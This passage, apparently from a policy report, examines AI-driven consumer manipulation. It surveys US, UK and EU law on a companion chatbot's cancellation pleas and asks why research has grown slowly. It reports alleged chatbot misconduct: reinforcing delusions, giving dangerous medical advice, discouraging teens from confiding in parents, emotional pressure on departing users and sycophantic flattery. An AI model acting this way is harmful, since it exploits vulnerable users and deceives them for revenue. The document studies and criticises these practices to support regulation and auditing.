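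Texas comes closest to a ban on manipulation. Since January 2026 it has prohibited AI systems intended to encourage people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes. The Texas law requires a more specific kind of harm and clearer intent than the AI Act, as the European Commission interprets it, and does not cover ordinary sales tactics.

The largest state cases against a chatbot company rely on older, general consumer laws. On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI separately. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the states accuse OpenAI of making ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, then abusing that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that Arizona also alleges ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from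 telling parents or friends what they have told it. OpenAI replied that it has protections for children and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. A small group of teenagers could still use it far more than that.

These are only allegations, but the states treat friendliness as part of the wrongdoing, which the FTC did not do in its past AI cases. State consumer law can also be expensive for companies. Levy reports that Meta agreed in August to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety, which resolved claims by nearly every state.

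### The United Kingdom

In April 2025, the British rules in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 (DMCC Act) replaced the regulations through which the United Kingdom had implemented the UCPD before leaving the EU. They keep the directive's main elements, including bans on misleading and aggressive practices, a professional diligence standard and a blacklist. An authority must still usually show that a practice is likely to change the average consumer's decision.

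The British test of vulnerability is wider. It includes "the circumstances they are in" alongside age, health and credulity, and unlike the proposed DFA, it does not require a circumstance grave enough to impair judgement. Someone who is lonely late at night would therefore be more likely to count as vulnerable in Britain, if the trader could foresee how the practice would affect people in her situation.

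The larger change in enforcement is that the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can now find a breach of consumer law itself, instead of having to ask a court to do so. It can also fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, compared with 6% in a Commission case under the DFA. Chronopoulos, in *Enforcing Unfair Competition Law Against AI-Driven Dark Patterns*, contrasts the CMA, which can reach binding decisions quickly and order a practice to stop in the meantime, with the FTC, which relies mainly on litigation. The FTC's case against Amazon took more than two years to reach trial.

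In November 2025 the CMA opened its first cases under the new power, investigating eight companies over conventional practices such as hidden fees, misleading time-limited offers and preselected extras.

Under the CMA's March 2026 guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business is responsible for its AI agent's actions just as it is for an employee's, even if another company built the agent. The business should tell customers that they are dealing with AI if this might affect their decisions, train the agent to respect cancellation rights, and monitor and correct it. The guidance is not binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) points out, but it would make it hard for a company to blame its supplier or its model.

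The CMA also recommends testing agents before release, for example by comparing two versions. The results could become evidence against a company if they show that an agent's plea keeps subscribers from leaving.

In a research report, *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), the CMA warns that more detailed personalisation could make steering less visible, especially where an agent aims to increase engagement or sales. It considers an agent "likely to be unlawful" if it steers, pressures or misleads consumers in ways that harm their economic interests. Any recommendation steers people to some degree, so whether steering is unlawful on this view depends largely on the harm. The CMA does not want new, sweeping regulation of AI, which it thinks could hold back innovation.

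### The companion chatbot under American law

If the lonely subscriber lived in the United States, the false ten-minute deadline would be a straightforward case of deception, because it is a specific claim about the price and would probably affect whether a reasonable person cancelled. ROSCA might also apply if the chatbot made cancelling difficult.

The line about missing her is harder to call deceptive because she knows she is talking to software. But if the company targeted lonely users, the FTC could judge the line from their standpoint. Under the proposed policy statement, the FTC could also argue that users expect a companion to care about them, not to pursue the company's revenue. The company would reply that every subscriber knows the company wants to be paid.

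Unfairness does not require a false belief, but it invites an argument about costs and benefits. Suppose that the chatbot sends the plea with a genuine discount of $5 a month for four months on a $15 subscription. As in the earlier test, of every 1,000 people who try to cancel, 60 stay because of the plea and 200 would have stayed anyway. The 60 each pay $40 for months they would not otherwise have bought, and the 200 each save $20:

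60 × $40 = $2,400 in losses

200 × $20 = $4,000 in savings

The company could argue that the practice does more good than harm. The FTC's best answer is that the savings come from the discount, which the company could have offered without the plea. The FTC would still have to explain why a woman who can cancel with one tap could not reasonably have avoided the loss. It could do so much more easily if the chatbot kept replying instead of cancelling.

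The table compares what an authority would have to prove about the plea if the deadline were genuine.

| Law | Conduct | Effect on her decision | Harm | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US deception | Claim, omission or practice likely to mislead a reasonable consumer | Likely to matter to the decision | No separate proof | Weak if she knows it is software |
| US unfairness | Any commercial practice | Injury not reasonably avoidable | Substantial and not outweighed by benefits | Uncertain, because she can cancel |
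| UCPD and DMCC Act, undue influence | Using a position of power to apply pressure | Likely to change the relevant consumer's decision | None required | Arguable, and stronger if the pleas continue |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | Material distortion | Significant, or reasonably likely to be | Probably fails on harm |

Undue influence fits the plea better than either American test because it directly concerns pressure. The FTC has to treat the same conduct as creating a false impression or causing a loss the consumer could not reasonably avoid, and neither describes what is wrong with using someone's loneliness to sell to her.

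The woman could not sue under section 5, because only the FTC can enforce it. Many state consumer laws allow individuals to sue, but she would again have to show that the message caused her loss. California's SB 243 would not help her if the chatbot had told her it was an AI and the company had a proper procedure for suicidal users.

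## Why research on AI-driven manipulation has grown more slowly

Literature reviews suggest that researchers have studied dark patterns on websites far more than manipulation by systems that adapt to the individual user. Some of this gap is real, but it is smaller than the paper counts suggest, because those counts also depend on when the reviewers searched and which search terms they used.

### What the reviews counted

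Three reviews cover dark patterns in general. *Mapping the Scholarship of Dark Pattern Regulation* (Yi and Li, 2024) reviews work on how to regulate them, and *Mapping the Landscape of Dark Patterns Scholarship* (Gray, Sánchez Chamorro and colleagues, 2023) reviews empirical studies. The third, published by Baroni and colleagues in August 2026, catalogues 126 types of deceptive pattern. Zinke-Wehlmann searched only for work on conversational systems. *AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) counts papers on each kind of AI system that the Act bans or treats as high-risk.

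| Review | Search date | Search terms | Papers kept | Papers on AI or conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi and Li | 14 November 2023 | "Dark pattern" and four similar phrases | 65 | 6 mainly on algorithms and AI (9.2%) |
| Gray and colleagues, 2023 | 13 September 2022 | "Dark patterns" | 79 | 2 on social robots, 1 on voice interfaces |
| Baroni and colleagues | 7 July 2022 | "Dark pattern", "malicious interface" and similar phrases | 97 | Commonest subjects were software design (22), social media (18) and cookie notices (14) |
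| Zinke-Wehlmann | February 2026 | Terms for chatbots and generative AI, combined with dark patterns | 28 | All |
| Kim and colleagues | 11 October 2024 | AI, plus regulation or governance, plus terms for each practice | 510 | All on AI, 75 of them on manipulation |

Yi and Li classified six papers (9.2%) under algorithms and AI, and 20 under the interfaces of websites and apps. They gave each paper only one theme, so they may have filed a paper about a recommender system under "platforms". The share of papers that touch on AI is therefore probably higher than 9.2%.

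The other two general reviews stopped searching for papers before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Even a perfect search in summer 2022 would have found little about chatbots built on language models. According to *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), the ACM Digital Library, a large computing archive, had 89 papers on large language models from 2022, 1,119 from 2023 and 5,074 from 2024. A catalogue published in August 2026 can therefore miss almost everything written about such chatbots, despite its recent date.

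Kim and colleagues found 75 papers on manipulation, second only to education (186) and ahead of the exploitation of vulnerabilities (64) and social scoring (two). (Their text also gives 86 for manipulation, but only 75 fits their total.) These figures hardly suggest neglect, but the 75 papers are a tiny part of the roughly 6,000 they found on AI governance and regulation. Some of the 75 may not concern the manipulation of people, because the search included every word beginning with "manipul". "Image" was among the ten most common words in the abstracts. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign of research on images that influence the subconscious, but some of those papers may be about doctored pictures.

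### Growth under other names

Researchers often study manipulation without calling it a dark pattern. Salvi and colleagues' book experiment has "commercial persuasion" in its title, De Freitas and colleagues' study of farewells has "emotional manipulation", and Akbulut and colleagues' study has "harmful manipulation". None of these phrases matches Yi and Li's search terms, although the papers' abstracts might. Yi and Li chose narrow terms because they thought the European Commission's 2022 study had lost relevance by including terms such as "manipulative persuasion". Narrow terms suit a review of dark patterns, but they make the result a poor guide to research on manipulation as a whole.

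Persuasion research has its own reviews. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) covers papers up to May 2025 that compare models directly with human persuaders, so it excludes most work on dark patterns. Other researchers study anthropomorphism, the tendency to treat a system as human. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising* (2026) includes 22 studies of chatbots, one from 2023, four from 2024 and 17 from 2025. Many researchers also study sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them.

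The age of each field matters too. Brignull coined "dark patterns" in 2010, but Gray and colleagues' 2023 review describes only a few papers a year in the mid-2010s and more than two dozen a year from 2021. Research on dark patterns took about a decade to reach that volume, while ChatGPT is only four years old. Research on chatbots may well have grown faster if each field is measured from its start. Age does not explain the slower growth of research on targeted advertising and recommender systems, since Calo described digital market manipulation in 2014.

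There are now many studies of what models say and several large experiments on persuasion. It is much harder to find studies of a commercial system that learns from one person over months, and of what that person then buys or cancels. Any explanation for the slow growth has to account for this particular shortage.

### Capturing what the user sees

AI-driven manipulation is harder to study because a chatbot's reply to one user may never appear again, whereas Mathur and colleagues could crawl thousands of shopping sites. Zinke-Wehlmann asks how anyone could audit influence that adapts to individuals and "leaves no stable artifact for external inspection".

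Anyone can question a chatbot, however. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) tests how questions that invite agreement, like the one in its title, affect sycophancy in 106 language models. Testing chatbots is in some ways easier than crawling websites, because a researcher can send the same prompt a thousand times and compare the answers.

But a fresh prompt includes no earlier conversation. The recipe assistant's remark about low-salt meals depended on a user having mentioned his father's stroke, perhaps weeks earlier. Researchers can easily collect a model's text, but not the months of conversation that lead up to a particular sentence. This explanation therefore accounts for the shortage of long-term studies much better than for a shortage of research on AI in general.

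### Measuring against the choice not made

The need for comparison groups probably does not explain why research on AI-driven manipulation has grown more slowly than research on dark patterns. Both fields need them to show that a practice changed someone's choice, and experiments cost far more than collecting screenshots. Yet research on dark patterns grew mostly without experiments. Of the 79 studies in Gray and colleagues' 2023 review, 36 examined the content of interfaces and only 14 ran experiments, about half of them on consent banners.

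A fake countdown timer is objectionable whether or not it works, so counting fake timers is useful in itself. A chatbot's warm remark, however, may be kindness or a sales technique, and measuring its effect helps researchers tell which. Counting suspicious phrases is a poor substitute for an experiment, since Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model behaves manipulatively does not consistently predict whether it succeeds. Their results also differed between topics and between countries. A finding about British investors may not hold for Indian patients, so researchers have to repeat expensive studies before they can generalise.

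### Definitions and datasets

Research on conversation lacks an agreed vocabulary. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) describes work on sycophancy as fragmented and conceptually underdeveloped. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) argues that the field has no coherent definition of sycophancy and that none of the measures it reviewed captures how people perceive the behaviour. For example, one study might count a polite compliment as sycophancy, while another might count only agreement with a false claim.

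Vague terms are a weak explanation for the slow growth. Baroni and colleagues found 47 different definitions of deceptive patterns in 97 articles, and another 22 articles gave no definition, yet research on deceptive patterns still grew. Vague terms make results hard to combine, but they seldom stop researchers from publishing and may even encourage it, because each team can propose its own taxonomy.

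Datasets do exist, and *SyPS* (2026) reuses three from an earlier benchmark, ELEPHANT, to test how far sycophancy depends on the wording of a prompt. One contains 3,027 requests for advice, and another contains 3,777 statements that rest on unsupported assumptions. The third consists of posts by people whom an online forum had judged to be in the wrong, so a model that takes the writer's side counts as sycophantic. Using the forum's judgment is a neat way to get a standard of comparison without asking the model's own user, although that judgment can also be wrong.

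Researchers studying manipulation in sales conversations may have to write their own examples. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) defines dark patterns in language models as manipulative or deceptive strategies carried out through conversation, and pairs scenarios containing them with neutral ones. *AI Watchdog* (2026) scripted a chatbot to flatter the user, favour a brand or claim a human memory at set points. Two people then checked 150 messages, 51 of which were supposed to contain a dark pattern. Scripting lets researchers test a detector against known answers, but a real system that has learned to retain subscribers may use tactics that researchers did not anticipate.

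### Who holds the conversations

Companies hold the chat logs, so outside researchers have to use substitutes. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (2026), for example, draws on 3,600 public posts and 140,416 comments from the second half of 2025. Researchers can learn from these what annoys people and how they respond. But people only complain about flattery they have noticed, and most participants in Salvi and colleagues' book experiment noticed no steering.

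Researchers without a company's logs or permission can build their own chatbot to test whether a tactic can work, as De Freitas and colleagues did. But they need the company's data to learn how often the tactic occurs and how it works on long-standing users. Lack of access to logs is the explanation that best fits the shortage of long-term commercial studies.

Dark-pattern research had an easier start partly because the finished designs were public, even though web companies kept their test results private. With an adaptive chatbot, both the test results and most of the output are private.

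### Two disciplines with separate journals

Of the 79 studies in Gray and colleagues' 2023 review, 40 appeared in venues for human-computer interaction and one in a law venue. This is partly because they excluded papers without data, which are the kind legal scholars mostly write. Of the 50 law papers in Yi and Li's review, 40 were theoretical, and half of the 50 did not engage with taxonomies of dark patterns. Only one of the 15 interface papers was an experiment designed to show cause and effect.

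Legal scholars and interface researchers borrow from each other. Legal scholars mostly take their definitions from interface research, and Brignull's is the most popular. The division between the two groups also existed while dark-pattern research grew rapidly, so it cannot explain much of why research on AI-driven manipulation has grown more slowly.

Designing experiments without lawyers probably makes the results less useful more than it slows the research. An interface researcher may measure how long people keep chatting, whereas a consumer authority would rather know how many of them gave up trying to cancel. A lawyer could point this out before the experiment begins, and measuring abandoned cancellations as well might take little extra work.

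### The recent start of the AI Act's bans

The AI Act's bans on manipulation have applied only since February 2025, and there seem to be no decisions under them to analyse. *What I'm Interested in is Something that Violates the Law* (Rossi and Parkin, 2026) also argues that the lack of case law under the AI Act and the DSA leaves it unclear what companies may do.

There are few case commentaries because there have been few cases, but researchers have not generally waited for court rulings. Kim and colleagues found their 75 papers on manipulation before any of the Act's bans applied. Consumer and data protection law had also covered much of the same conduct for years. Psychologists can study whether a pleading chatbot keeps subscribers without Article 5 being in force. The delay may still have affected funding and the choice of topics, though there is little evidence either way.

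### What regulators need from detection tools

Rossi and Parkin's study is mainly about what regulators need from software that detects dark patterns. Researchers keep building such software and say that it will help regulators, but they have rarely consulted them. Between January and April 2025, Rossi and Parkin interviewed nine practitioners in the EU. Three worked for consumer protection agencies, three for data protection agencies, and one each for a business, a policy-making organisation and a non-governmental organisation.

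Most investigations narrow as they proceed. An agency may begin by sweeping thousands of websites, then screen the results and choose a few companies to pursue. It gathers more information, decides whether there is a violation, acts on it and, in some cases, checks that the company has made the changes. The main limit is the agency's capacity. One consumer official said that regulators "cannot fine 30,000 businesses even in 100 years", so a tool that finds 30,000 suspicious pages may only add to their backlog.

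Detecting a pattern does not establish a breach, because the facts that make it unlawful may not be on the screen. Software can record a message that only two rooms are left, but it has no access to the hotel's bookings. The agency has to get those from the company, sometimes through an unannounced inspection, and then match the facts to a legal provision. The same official said that "even the mentioning of a dark pattern doesn't mean anything to me". Matching is easiest where the law has a blacklist or a court has already decided a similar case.

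The practitioners also need evidence that will survive a challenge in court. They want tools that record when and how each item was collected, give results that others can reproduce, and keep confidential material secure. Several favoured open-source software because they can inspect it and do not have to go through public procurement. Opinions on language models varied. One official was surprised that a tool had found more possible dark patterns than the staff, while others worried about invented findings and did not want to rely on output they could not explain. All wanted people to make the legal decisions.

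Rossi and Parkin compared nine academic tools against these needs. All nine could help with a broad sweep, but only four, all dealing with cookie banners, connected their findings to legal violations. Most tools that collected data did not timestamp it, which could make it much less useful as evidence.

The nine practitioners were recruited through contacts and recommendations, so their views cannot be assumed to represent those of all European regulators, and they were asked about interfaces, not chatbots. But the problems they describe would be worse with chatbots. They feared that companies might avoid scrutiny by moving deception from the screen into their own systems, where an adaptive chatbot already makes its choices. If a tool flags the line "I'll miss you", an authority still has to find out who received it, what the company had rewarded the chatbot for, and whether fewer people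 cancelled as a result.

### Simulated users

Software that simulates a customer can hold thousands of conversations without exposing anyone to harm. De Freitas and colleagues used it to show that several popular companion apps often responded to goodbyes with emotional pressure. Regulators similarly browse with "sock puppets", fake accounts that behave like real users.

Investigators could also use simulated users to test for personalisation. Suppose an investigator creates 200 accounts on the recipe app and has each one turn down the paid plan. Beforehand, half of the accounts mention a sick father and the other half say nothing about family. If 40 of the 100 accounts that mentioned a sick father receive a guilt-inducing reply, but only five of the others do, the app is very probably using what people have told it. The investigator does not need access to the model or to any real user's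 private information.

The test would show how the app treats people but not how they react, because a simulated user cannot feel guilty. Akbulut and colleagues warn that simulation results are only as good as the simulation's resemblance to real behaviour. Months of history are also hard to fake. A company might recognise the test accounts and treat them differently; Rossi and Parkin report that some businesses already block visits from government addresses.

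### Donated conversations

Real users can supply the history that simulations lack. A user who obtains her data under Article 15 of the GDPR can give it to researchers, who could then follow the same relationship from the first message to an attempted cancellation. De Freitas and colleagues have already used chat logs to establish some basic facts, such as how often users say goodbye.

Donors are unlikely to be typical, though. People who are ashamed of how much they confide in a chatbot may be the least willing to share the logs. Rare harms are easy to miss as well. If a chatbot seriously manipulates one user in 200, the chance that 300 randomly chosen donors include none of the victims is

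0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 22%.

A donated chat log contains only the conversation that took place. Researchers may see that a user stayed after the chatbot pleaded with her, but not whether she would have stayed anyway or what the company had trained the system to achieve. Logs can also contain other people's private information, such as the medical history of a user's father, so researchers have to remove a lot of material before sharing a dataset.

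### Data access under the DSA

Article 40 of the DSA lets approved researchers request internal data from very large platforms and search engines to study systemic risks. The data could include the results of a company's own experiments, such as TikTok's test of its safer feed.

The Commission's detailed rules for researchers' requests for non-public data took effect only in October 2025, so researchers have had little time to use this procedure to produce findings about manipulation. A separate rule gives them access to public data, but public posts are of limited help because they do not show what a recommender system predicted about each reader or what a chatbot told someone in private.

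Companies can ask to change a data request that would expose trade secrets, which could well include a model's training rewards. The larger limit is which services the rules cover. Researchers may have to argue over whether ordinary ChatGPT conversations belong to the search service that the Commission designated, and a companion app with two million lonely users is far too small to be covered.

### Model audits

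In a model audit, researchers test the system directly with prompts whose wording they control. They can compare many models quickly and repeat the test after each update. *SyPS* ran every item in its datasets through nine openly available models under several wordings. Such an audit can show that a small change in phrasing makes a model more agreeable, which is useful for developers and hard to discover from complaints.

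Researchers may audit a different version of a model from the one customers use. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) states the problem in its title. A model may behave differently through the programming interface (API) that researchers use than in the public app, where the company adds its own instructions and the user's stored history. An authority that relied only on API tests could clear a product that manipulates people, or accuse one that does not.

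Access to the company's systems would solve part of this problem. An auditor could run the same conversations on versions of the model from before and after the company trained it to retain subscribers. If pleading became much more common after that training, the company would struggle to claim it was accidental. The auditor would still need human participants, or records of what users did, to find out whether the pleading kept anyone from leaving.
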